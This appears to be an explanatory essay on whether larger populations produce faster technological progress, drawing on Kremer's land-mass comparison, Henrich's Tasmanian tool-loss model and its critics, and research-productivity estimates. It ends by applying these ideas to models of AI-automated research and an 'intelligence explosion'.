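Around 10,000 BC, at the end of the last ice age, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several parts of the inhabited world. For the next 11,500 years, the peoples of the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania had almost no contact with one another. Kremer uses this separation as a natural experiment. He assumes that every region began with the same tools and the same number of people per square kilometre. Larger regions would have started with more potential inventors, so by the time of Columbus they should have had better technology and denser populations.

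### Five land masses

The regions do rank in that order. In 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians and Tasmanians were both hunter-gatherers, but only the mainlanders had boomerangs and spear-throwers. Flinders Island, near Tasmania, has an area of only 680 square kilometres, and its inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

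| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² | People per km² in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | – |

Kremer reasons that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance that the four regions' ranking by technology would exactly match their ranking by population would be 1 in 24, since four regions can be ranked in 24 ways. Including Flinders Island as a fifth region lowers the chance to 1 in 120.

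That probability is small, but it rests on very few cases. Without Tasmania and Flinders Island, it would be 1 in 6. Any other advantage of a large land mass would produce the same ranking.

The population densities fit Kremer's model less well. Estimates differ on whether Tasmania was more or less densely populated than Australia. Kremer answers that more than half of Australia is desert, so Tasmania probably had fewer people relative to the quality of its land. His model also predicts nearly the same density for both, because neither had enough people to advance much technologically in 11,500 years.

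The Americas are a bigger problem for the model, because they had more than six times as many people per square kilometre as it predicts. Kremer's figure of 14 million people is a low estimate, and a higher one would widen the gap.

The model reaches the Old World's density by 1500 only if population growth rises by 3.35 percentage points for each additional billion people, about six times the 0.52 points Kremer found in the history of world population. At the higher value, the Old World's population would have been growing by 1.4 percent a year in 1500, when the world's actual rate was about 0.25 percent, and would have become infinite around 1573.

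Kremer suggests that the starting figures may be wrong. If the world had 10 million people in 10,000 BC instead of 4 million, and sub-Saharan Africa counts as a separate region, the model predicts about 0.2 people per square kilometre in the Americas. With the same 10 million and the whole world as one unit, the growth coefficient falls to 0.85 points. The size of the misfit therefore depends heavily on a guess about the population in 10,000 BC. The simple equation may also be wrong. Kremer credits the economist David Romer with noticing that a φ above 1 and a λ below 1 could match the Americas, though modern data contradict those values.

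### Wild species and the start of farming

Larger land masses differed from smaller ones in more than population. The blog Athenarium points out that Australia had no major crops or animals suitable for domestication until Europeans brought them. Even with a large population after the ice age, Australians might have remained hunter-gatherers.

Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared the territories of modern countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They did this mainly to test the Malthusian half of Kremer's loop, in which better technology raises population but not income per person.

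A simple correlation between technology and population density could not settle the question, because dense populations may produce better technology. Ashraf and Galor therefore used the date at which each territory took up farming as a stand-in for its later technology. They used only the variation in those dates that they could trace to the number of wild plant and animal species suitable for domestication. Medieval populations could not have affected which species lived there thousands of years earlier.

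Territories that began farming earlier or had more productive land had significantly denser populations in all three years. Neither advantage had a significant effect on income per person, and the estimated effects on income were about a tenth as large as those on density. The pattern held when Ashraf and Galor allowed for latitude, access to water and distance from the most advanced societies. Similarly, territories whose technology advanced more between 1000 BC and AD 1 gained more people over the next thousand years, but the advance had little effect on their incomes.

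The population figures come from McEvedy and Jones's atlas and include many guesses. Ancient incomes are even harder to estimate. If compilers assume that most people lived near subsistence, a regression will find little effect of technology on income even if there was one. The result for population density is therefore more convincing than the result for income.

Ashraf and Galor's results weaken Kremer's comparison by offering another reason for the Old World's lead, although they did not test whether more people produced better technology. Large land masses had more potential inventors, but they also tend to have more species, which gave their inhabitants more plants and animals to domesticate. Four regions are too few to separate the effects of these two advantages.

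### How a small population can lose a skill

Nobody farmed in either Australia or Tasmania, so domesticable species cannot explain the difference in their technology. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, attributes it to the number of people who could learn from one another.

People reached Tasmania by land about 34,000 years ago. After the sea isolated them, they made fewer and fewer bone tools. At one site, Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago, and so do fish bones at around the same time, although fish had apparently been an important food. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanian toolkit had only about 24 items. The Aboriginal Australians across Bass Strait had almost all of these and hundreds more,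 including nets, barbed spears and sewn bark canoes.

In Henrich's model, N people learn a skill, such as making nets, and all try to copy the best net-maker. Copying is difficult, so a typical learner falls short of the best by an amount m. Learners also vary, by an amount w, and a few turn out better than the person they copied. The next generation then copies the best of these. Henrich calls the two quantities α and β, which have other meanings in growth models. With his assumptions about how copies vary, average skill changes in each generation by

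w × (0.577 + ln N) − m

The first term is the gain from having many learners. The best of a thousand attempts is usually better than the best of ten, so the gain rises with N. If it is smaller than m, each generation is less skilled than the last. Skill therefore survives only if the number of learners exceeds

N* = e^(m/w − 0.577)

The ratio m/w measures how hard a skill is to copy. The table gives the change in average skill, in units of w, for four levels of difficulty.

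| Difficulty, m/w | Learners needed (N*) | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 227 | +2.9 | +1.3 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9 | +0.3 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.1 | −1.7 |

Henrich estimates that Tasmania had about 4,000 people. Men and women learned different skills, and children and old people rarely took up new ones, so each skill had about 800 learners. Before the flood, these learners had belonged to a network that reached into Australia. If the number of learners fell from 4,000 to 800, the two easier skills in the table would still improve, though more slowly, while the skill at level 8 would start to decline. This could explain why Tasmanians' stone tools became slightly finer while their bone tools disappeared.

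Population size matters much less in Henrich's model than in Kremer's. Doubling the population doubles technological growth in Kremer's simple equation. In Henrich's model, doubling the number of learners adds 0.69w to the change in skill, whether the number rises from 500 to 1,000 or from 5 million to 10 million. With 1,000 learners, a 1 percent increase in their number raises the gain from copying by only 0.13 percent.

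The hardest skill that a population of size N can maintain has a difficulty of 0.577 + ln N. If better techniques are also harder to copy, a population of constant size improves up to that limit and then stops. The scale effect would then be weak.

### Whether Tasmanians really lost much

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argue that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. These were simple tools, made by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians kept weaving baskets and building waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, which were all harder to make. If a shortage of learners had caused the loss, the harder skills should have disappeared first.

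The anthropologist Dwight Read had earlier challenged Henrich's account in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), which asked whether the Tasmanians had imitated badly or had adequate technology for their island. The evidence on fishing is also uncertain. Henrich cites an archaeologist's suggestion that the early fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, but replies that people kept butchering seals after the fish bones disappeared.

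Henrich also compares Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. Tierra del Fuego is colder, but its people also lived on seals, birds and shellfish. Unlike the Tasmanians, they had bows, fishing nets and sewn clothing, and making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. This is good evidence that such tools were useful in a harsh coastal climate.

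The contrast between Tasmanian and mainland Australian tools does not show that Tasmanians once had the tools they lacked. Henrich himself describes most of the missing items as things that Tasmanians had lost or never developed. If mainland Australians invented some of their tools after the separation, the contrast supports Kremer's claim that larger populations invent more, rather than Henrich's claim that small ones lose technology.

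Vaesen and colleagues also object to the assumption that everyone copies the best person. They argue that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents. The link between population size and skill disappears if people copy only their parents or whatever most others do, and it holds only for some population sizes if they copy at random.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) point out in their reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, that Henrich's original article had already allowed for learning from parents. Suppose people copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise. The change in skill is then multiplied by p, so skill changes more slowly, but N* stays the same. The link disappears only if p is zero. They argue that p is rarely zero, because people commonly learn from their parents first and later copy somebody better. Among the Aka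 foragers of central Africa, for example, boys learn hunting from great elephant hunters.

The assumption about how copies vary matters less. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, replaced Henrich's distribution with a normal distribution and still found that smaller populations lose complex skills, though the risk was somewhat lower.

### Counting tools

Researchers have tested the idea more widely by counting tools in many societies. They usually count both the kinds of tool and the parts in each. A stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, while a crab trap with a baited lever may have 16.

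*Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten Pacific societies around the time of early European contact. The largest, Hawaii, had about 275,000 people. Societies with smaller populations had fewer and simpler tools. Islands suit this test because the sea limits contact and the societies all foraged in similar waters, but ten is a small sample.

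Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, also found that larger populations had more technology, this time in 40 small-scale farming and herding groups. Population size accounted for 27 percent of the variation in the number of kinds of tool and 39 percent of the variation in the total number of tool parts. The risk of food shortage did not explain the differences.

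A study of hunter-gatherers gave a different result. *Tool use as adaptation* reports that Collard and colleagues found environmental risk to be the best predictor of toolkits among North American groups of the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries. People had more elaborate and specialised tools where food was more likely to run short.

Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other explanation. Only the two on Pacific islanders and food producers supported an effect of population. Those two results might instead reflect specialisation, since a larger society can support full-time blacksmiths and carpenters, who become more skilled because they practise more. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012) finds that the Pacific data do not support Henrich's model.

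Henrich and colleagues object that several of the six negative studies used much the same data, and that one contained no statistical test. They also question the population figures. They compared the numbers used for 15 Californian and neighbouring groups with an older survey that included only groups with reliable counts. Only one figure matched. For the Yokuts of the northern foothills, the negative studies used a population of 360, but the survey gave 3,900. Errors this large could hide a real effect of population size on technology.

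A more basic difficulty is that the theory concerns the number of people who share knowledge, while the tests use the population of each named group. Collard's data list nine Shoshone groups as separate societies, although these groups intermarried and met for yearly rituals. Other groups in the sample traded over long distances using shell money. Comparing each group's tools with its own population is like testing whether large American cities have more kinds of tool than small ones, even though the cities share knowledge.

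The objection is reasonable, but researchers could use it to dismiss almost any negative result. A fair test needs an independent measure of contact between groups. The studies of hunter-gatherers had no such measure, so the effect of population in these societies has been neither tested nor refuted.

### Experiments with groups

In the laboratory, researchers can set the group size and control who learns from whom. Henrich and colleagues describe an experiment by Derex and colleagues (2013), who showed players how to make a simple tool that earned little and a complex one that earned more but was easier to get wrong. Small groups were much more likely than large ones to lose the complex tool for good and fall back on the simple one. Players could see how well others had done and choose whom to copy, so the result does not depend on everyone copying the best player.

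Other teams have found in the laboratory that larger groups do better at tasks such as tying knots and solving jigsaw puzzles. Outside the laboratory, the anthropologist Adrian Bell studied women in Tonga who were learning an unfamiliar weaving technique and estimated m and w from their results. He concluded that such a skill could plausibly die out if the teachers were not good enough. Tongans had lost this technique after European contact and were reconstructing it from an old piece in a museum.

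Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, found the opposite effect. Their participants made paper planes, and each new generation could study planes from the one before. Flight distances improved over the generations when participants saw one person's plane, but not when they saw two or four people's planes, even though they then had better planes to copy. People who learned alone improved about as much as those who saw one plane.

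An exploratory analysis suggested that studying several planes had overloaded participants' memory. Martens argued that signs of prestige would have helped them decide whom to copy. In their *Reply to Martens* (2019), Fay and colleagues call this plausible but say their experiment did not test it. Having more people to copy helps only if learners can pick out the skilled ones, which may be easier over years in a village than in a short experiment. The experiments show that group size can affect skill in the way Henrich describes, but they are too short to show how strongly it did so over thousands of years.

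### Size and contact

If technology depends on shared knowledge, contact between groups should partly make up for small populations. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity* (2023) points out that groups in contact can also combine their ideas.

Several historical cases fit this pattern. The Tiwi lived on two islands 50 kilometres off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland. They numbered about 5,500 and, in a comparison of 23 foraging societies that Henrich cites, tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest tools for getting food. The people of Tierra del Fuego were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians, but they also exchanged techniques with larger populations to the north. Their basketry and clothing resembled those of the Chilean coast.

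Kremer describes similar cases in Britain and Japan. Rising seas cut Britain off around 5500 BC, and it then fell behind the rest of Europe. Immigrants brought farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC. Japan also received much of its early technology from the Asian mainland, so neither society had to invent these things itself.

A large population does not protect a skill that only a few people practise. In the ancient Levant, a few potters used a wheel technique to make vessels for the elite. The technique disappeared twice when the elite lost power, although it was faster than working by hand. Henrich and colleagues report that it lasted only after many more potters had learned it.

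The evidence therefore supports an effect of population size mainly in very small societies, where a few thousand isolated people may struggle to keep difficult skills or invent new ones. The evidence is weaker for larger populations, and it does not show that technology grows in proportion to the number of people, as Kremer's simple model assumes. The evidence for the effect of contact between societies comes from a few histories in which population size, climate and wild species also differed. If contact does work as these histories suggest, merging two isolated societies could advance technology without any population growth, and a growing population that splits into isolated groups could fall behind.

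## How quickly ideas get harder to find, and what extra researchers add

Modern data on research spending and productivity let economists estimate β and λ more directly than they can from ancient populations or island toolkits. The forecasts for a shrinking population and for AI researchers depend on both. Extra researchers eventually raise technology less if β is high, and they speed up its growth less at first if λ is low.

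### Research productivity in the economy, chips, crops and medicine

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the effective number of researchers. To find that number, they divide research spending by the wage of highly educated workers. If a company spends $100 million on research and such workers earn $100,000, it has 1,000 effective researchers.

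With λ = 1, the idea production function makes research productivity equal to δA^−β. When technology grows by 1 percent, research productivity therefore falls by β percent, so

β = (yearly fall in research productivity) / (yearly growth of technology)

In fully endogenous models β is 0, so research productivity should stay constant. In the United States, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while TFP growth has fallen somewhat. Research productivity has therefore dropped by a factor of 41, or about 5 percent a year. At that pace it halves every 14 years, so the economy has to double its research effort just as often to keep growing at the same rate.

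Economy-wide totals cannot rule out Young and others' explanation that extra researchers spread out over more products, so Bloom and colleagues also studied single technologies. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then.

They compared growth in crop yields per acre with research on better seeds, first alone and then combined with research on protecting crops from pests and weeds. Seed research for corn rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, yet yields did not grow any faster. The table gives the results for corn and cotton next to those for chips and the US economy.

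| Technology | Yearly fall in research productivity | Yearly growth of technology | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 5.1% | 1.65% | 3.1 |
| Computer chips | 6.8% | 35% | 0.2 |
| Corn, seed research | 9.9% | 1.4% | 7.2 |
| Corn, seed and crop protection research | 6.2% | 1.4% | 4.5 |
| Cotton, seed research | 3.4% | 1.4% | 2.5 |
| Cotton, seed and crop protection research | −1.3% (a rise) | 1.4% | −0.9 |

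In medicine, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress by the years of life saved by falling death rates. In the mid-1980s, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, that had fallen to just over one year. For breast cancer, it fell from about 16 years to less than one. But research productivity had risen in both cases between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so ideas in a field may get easier to find before they get harder, a pattern that a constant β cannot describe.

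### Why chips have such a low β

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the whole economy, yet β for chips is only about a fifteenth as large because chips improved so much. Transistor density doubled more than 20 times in about 43 years, while research effort doubled only about four times, so each doubling of density raised the number of researchers needed for the next by only about 15 percent. In the whole economy, where β is 3.1, each doubling of TFP multiplies the number of researchers needed to keep up the same growth rate by more than eight.

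Jones notes that a β of about 3 for the economy means a φ of about −2. For chips, φ is 0.8. A constant number of researchers would therefore add a larger number of transistors each year but a smaller amount to TFP.

The extra chip researchers still made a large difference. With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, keeping the number of researchers at its early-1970s level would have raised density about 1,000-fold over 43 years, instead of the actual 3 million-fold. In an economy with β = 3.1 and TFP initially growing at 1.65 percent a year, TFP doubles over the same period if research effort rises fast enough to maintain that growth rate. If the number of researchers stays constant, TFP rises by about 46 percent.

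The value of β also depends on how one measures technology. If a chip's speed rises with the square root of its transistor density, speed grows half as fast as density, and the same history gives a β of 0.4 for speed instead of 0.2 for density. Doubling transistor density also does not double anybody's income. The low β for chips therefore does not show that a chip researcher does more for the economy than a plant breeder.

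In the software loop, the choice of unit is less arbitrary, because a doubling of efficiency means a doubling of the research workforce.

### Which research to count

The results for corn show how much the definition of research matters. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production* that when a field is new, narrow counts of research often grow faster than broad ones because they start from a smaller base. For chess programs, one could count only the people who work on the best programs, or everyone who works on game-playing software. The narrow count will usually give a higher β.

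Research in other fields can also contribute. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but they could not decide which research to count, because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all made light cheaper and came from different fields. They left light out and reported only the cases where they trusted that they had matched the research to its results.

If research effort in the whole US economy had really grown by 3 percent a year instead of the measured 4.3 percent, research productivity would have fallen by 3.8 percent a year, and β would be 2.3. An overcount of this size would matter for forecasts, but β would still be well above zero.

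Errors in measured productivity can push the estimate of β either way, because TFP depends on how economists estimate the contributions of capital, labour and education. If part of measured growth came from better allocation of workers, as Jones argues, new ideas contributed less and the true β is higher than estimated. The uncertainty is very large for China, where one study found TFP growth of 3.6 percent a year between 1978 and 2004, while a widely used international dataset implies growth close to zero.

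### Less able researchers

The share of Americans who work in research has grown several times. If the people best suited to research were already doing it, the newcomers were less able on average, which would have lowered research productivity even if ideas had become no harder to find. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, try to measure this effect. In their model, workers choose between research and other jobs according to how good they are at each, so the spread of earnings in each sector provides evidence about the ability of the people who chose it. They conclude that the average ability of researchers has fallen substantially.

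Dividing research spending by wages already corrects for part of this, because less able researchers should earn less. Erdil and colleagues doubt that the correction is complete.

A fall in average researcher ability would lower β only moderately unless the fall was enormous. If average ability had halved since the 1930s and the data did not correct for this, research productivity per unit of ability would have dropped by a factor of about 20 instead of 41. The β for the US economy would then be 2.5 instead of 3.1. Average ability would have had to fall more than twelvefold for β to be as low as 1.

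Ekerdt and Wu stress that the effect is temporary, because average ability stops falling once the share of people in research stops rising. A β estimated from the past century would therefore understate future growth. It could also mislead forecasts about AI, because all copies of a program are equally able.

### Whether ideas or growth became scarcer

In *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2025) linked 46 years of patents to the US firms that owned them. They examined the path from research to growth in two steps, first how many patents researchers produced and then how much firms grew after patenting.

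The number of patents per researcher rose, and there was little sign of a general decline in high-quality patents. The link between patents and firms' growth was also fairly stable, but the part of growth unrelated to patents declined. Bloom and colleagues may therefore have attributed a slowdown with other causes to research, which would make their β too high.

The argument depends on how well patents measure ideas. Erdil and colleagues note that changes in patent law can raise the number of patents without any change in research. Herzer's comparison of patents with output per worker also suggested that many patents add little to technology. Crop yields and transistor counts do not have this problem, but they cover only a few technologies, so Fort and colleagues' explanation could still hold for much of the economy.

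### Why β and λ are hard to separate

All these estimates of β assume that λ is 1. If researchers duplicate much of one another's work, part of the fall in research productivity comes from crowding rather than a shortage of easy ideas. When research and technology both grow steadily, the steady-state formula implies that their growth rates determine only the ratio λ/β.

The table shows three pairs of values with the same ratio, assuming that technology initially grows at a steady 1 percent a year. Permanently doubling the number of researchers eventually raises technology by 25 percent in every row, but the path to that increase differs greatly.

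| λ | β | Growth right after a doubling of researchers | Years until half the boost is gone | Growth right after a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 2% | 13 | 1,000 times as fast |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 1.41% | 35 | 32 times as fast |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 1.19% | 79 | 6 times as fast |

The ratio is usually enough to forecast the effects of slow population change, but λ matters at least as much for a sudden wave of AI researchers. The same history of steady growth is consistent with either a sixfold or a thousandfold acceleration, depending on λ.

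Estimating λ, β and δ takes at least three periods of data on research and growth in principle, four if there is random variation, and far more in practice. Erdil and colleagues often cannot reject a λ of zero, at which the number of researchers makes no difference. This does not show that research is useless, because research effort usually rises smoothly over time, so an equation in which technology improves on its own can fit the data about as well.

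Progress in some fields also comes in jumps, which makes the effect of extra researchers harder to see. The chess program Stockfish improved gradually from 2013, then jumped in 2020, when its developers added a neural network. Erdil and colleagues model such jumps explicitly, but their estimates of λ and β change substantially with their assumptions about the randomness, and there is little theoretical basis for choosing among those assumptions.

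Older estimates, many based on patents, vary widely. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists values of λ from 0.10 to 0.85 and values of φ from 0.02 to 1.44. Kremer's argument against a φ above 1 rules out the top of that range. Erdil and colleagues cite two later reviews that combined many such estimates and found that returns diminish only weakly as knowledge accumulates but fairly strongly as research effort increases. These findings point to a λ well below 1 and a lower β than Bloom and colleagues report.

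### Estimates for software

For software, researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β, which must exceed 1 for the software loop to accelerate. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares his own estimate with earlier ones. The chess estimate comes from Erdil and colleagues, the first computer vision estimate from Davidson and Houlden, and the other two from Ho and Whitfill.

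| Software | λ/β | Range | β if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.2 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.8 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.8 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.5 |
| AI systems, Tadepalli's estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.9 |

All five central estimates are well above the US economy's ratio of about one-third, so extra research seems to improve software much more than technology in general. But only the range for language models lies entirely above 1.

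Much of the uncertainty is about how fast software has improved. Tadepalli takes the number of staff at leading AI companies to be growing about 2.4-fold a year. He combines four estimates of progress, giving most attention to the falling cost of running AI systems, because that determines how many AI researchers a company can afford to run. Dividing each estimate separately by the growth in staff, in logarithms, gives very different ratios:

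| Measure of progress | Yearly improvement | λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| Computation to run a model at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Computation to train a language model to a fixed standard | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Computation to train an image classifier to a fixed standard | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Gains in language models that do not depend on their size | 1.09-fold | 0.1 |

The last estimate comes from a team that retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. The innovations it studied made training almost 7,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Most of that gain came from changes that help large models much more than small ones, and only a 2.6-fold gain did not depend on model size. Many of these innovations would have helped much less if developers had not kept buying more computers. Past progress may therefore overstate what AI researchers could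 achieve on a fixed set of machines.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also arrive at a ratio of about 1. They assume that the efficiency of AI training and research effort both triple each year. If efficiency instead grew tenfold a year, as one recent estimate suggests, the ratio would be about 2.1. If it grew by 50% a year, as an estimate for small models suggests, the ratio would be below 0.4.

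Cunningham and colleagues count computers as well as people as research effort, because AI companies use most of their research computing for experiments. Counting staff alone would credit researchers with discoveries that also needed far more computing power. The companies do not publish how they divide their budgets between the two, so Cunningham and colleagues had to guess how fast total research effort grew.

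Dividing one growth rate by another is also risky in such a young field. The method works best when growth has been steady for a long time, but AI companies' staff numbers have grown rapidly only since late 2022. Tadepalli's main measure of progress covers less than two years, from April 2024 to November 2025. New staff may take longer than that to produce their best work, which would make the ratio too low.

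### Soviet mathematicians and German chemists

A sudden arrival of researchers can show effects that are hard to see in a smooth trend. When the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, about a third of them to the United States. Soviet mathematics had developed largely apart from American mathematics and was strong in different fields. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) used this difference to compare Americans who had worked on the newcomers' subjects with those who had not, before and after 1992.

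After the Soviet mathematicians arrived, Americans whose fields overlapped with theirs published less than other American mathematicians. They were also more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing, and less likely to write a highly influential paper. The Soviet mathematicians' own work roughly made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that their arrival greatly increased the total output of American mathematics.

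Universities did not create many more jobs for mathematicians, and journals had limited space. When a newcomer took a post that an American would otherwise have held, the number of working mathematicians hardly changed. This limits what the study can show about λ, which its results would otherwise put near zero. It mainly shows that extra researchers add little if the number of research positions stays fixed. It is weaker evidence on whether two mathematicians with secure jobs would duplicate each other's work. For AI researchers, the equivalent limit could be the computers available for experiments.

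An earlier migration had the opposite effect. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists from German universities in 1933, and many of the chemists among them moved to the United States. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, compared US inventors' patenting in the émigrés' fields with their patenting in the fields of other German chemists. Patents rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields relative to the others.

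The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to boom in America anyway. To check this, Moser and colleagues looked at the fields where dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, whether or not they later moved to the United States, and again found a substantial increase. Most of the increase came from people new to the field. Inventors already working there did not become much more productive.

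The chemists therefore drew more researchers into their field, whereas the mathematicians pushed some out of theirs. Industrial chemistry could expand to make room for newcomers, but university mathematics could not. The émigrés also brought knowledge that Americans lacked, so the increase in patents reflects a rise in both A and L within the United States. Some of the new inventors may have left other branches of chemistry. If so, the 31 percent overstates the gain to American chemistry as a whole.

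### Expellees in postwar Germany

After the Second World War, about 8 million ethnic Germans expelled from eastern Europe settled in West Germany, raising its population by almost 20 percent. In *Market Size and Spatial Growth*, Peters (2022) compared counties that received many of them with counties that received few. Because few of the newcomers were researchers, the comparison tests how more people affect an economy through their work, their spending and the firms they make worthwhile to start.

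Counties with more expellees had persistently larger populations, more manufacturing jobs and higher income per person, the opposite of what the Malthusian link predicts. Peters fitted a growth model to these differences and estimated that the settlement raised West German income per person by about 12 percent after 25 years.

Each 1 percent increase in population raised income by about 0.6 percent within 25 years, based on a 20 percent larger population and a 12 percent higher income. The 0.89 that Jones cites from this study is the eventual effect. The newcomers mostly settled in the countryside, where housing had survived the bombing, and helped turn farming areas into industrial ones. An already industrial country could not repeat the gain from that change.

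The result also depends on a model to extend the county-level findings to the whole country. As Jones warned, comparing regions alone does not show whether activity is new or has moved from elsewhere.

### Measurements that would narrow the range

An experiment would tell us more about λ than a longer record of steady growth. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and computing power. This would be expensive with human researchers but cheaper with AI systems. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computers, or twice both. The first two answers would show whether computers hold research back. The third would give a rough value for λ, since doubling both leaves neither input scarce.

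The rate at which software becomes more efficient is the most useful number for estimating the ratio λ/β in AI. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning that rate alone would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent. Companies could help by publishing how much computation they used for each model they have trained since 2024, and by measuring efficiency at several model sizes to separate gains that depend on size from those that do not. They could also publish how much of their research spending goes to researchers, engineers, experiments and AI labour.

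For the wider economy, economists most need a measure of research effort that accounts for ability, matched to direct measures of what the research achieved. Records that follow researchers' earnings and careers would help measure effort. More series like crop yields and transistor counts would help measure results, especially in services, where most people in rich countries work and output is hardest to measure.

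## Whether AI in today's laboratories behaves like a larger research workforce

The idea production function represents research labour as a single number, L, so a large enough group of beginners can always match one outstanding researcher. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible. The same doubt applies to AI systems, because running a million copies of one may not help if it cannot do some part of the research.

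His model therefore separates progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Better efficiency adds AI researchers without adding computers, so it has the same role in his model as population growth has in Jones's theory.

### Why capability and efficiency must both improve

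Let L be the number of human researchers, X the amount of AI labour in researcher-equivalents and f the share of tasks that AI can do. The tasks are weak links, and people concentrate on the ones that AI cannot do. Research effort then has two ceilings:

- L + X, the total supply of labour
- L × (1/(1 − f))^(1/(1−σ)), the most that people could achieve with unlimited help on the automated tasks

The table shows research effort as a multiple of what the human researchers would achieve alone. It uses Tadepalli's central value for the elasticity of substitution, σ = 0.61.

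| AI labour, as a multiple of human labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% of tasks | 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 99 | 5.5 | 68 | 100 |
| 999 | 5.8 | 206 | 958 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 367 | 134,000 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, raising AI labour from 9 to 999 times the human workforce adds less than 40 percent to research effort. If AI labour stays at 9 times the human workforce, raising the share of tasks it can do from 90 to 99 percent adds nothing, because the same computers have to cover more tasks. The software loop in which L = C × A applies only if AI can do every task.

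Progress on a fixed set of computers can keep accelerating only if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles both the efficiency of AI and the second ceiling. Tadepalli calls the number of doublings produced by each doubling of research the returns, so the efficiency returns and the capability returns must both exceed 1.

### How fast AI takes over research tasks

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns, which are λ/β for AI software, at 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The capability returns are harder to estimate because no public record lists the tasks in AI research and the dates when AI became able to do them, so he uses METR's measurements of task length. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, and the time horizon of the best systems has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

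Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. From the lengths of 96 METR tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. He counts only 46 percent of the growth in time horizons, because the rest came from more training compute. On these figures, each doubling of cumulative research cuts the human-only share of tasks by a factor of about 2.5 and raises the second ceiling about 11-fold. The capability returns are 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

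The result does not depend heavily on σ. With Tadepalli's other central values, the capability returns would be 1.9 at Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, and about 1.35 if tasks had to be done in fixed proportions. The assumed distribution of task lengths is less secure, because METR chose tasks that it could give to both people and machines, and real research may include more projects that last months or years. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, a doubling of the time horizon automates only about 30 percent of the remaining work. Combined with a σ of 0.3, this lowers the capability returns to 0.77.

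In 200,000 simulations with different combinations of inputs, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of cases.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (an intelligence explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
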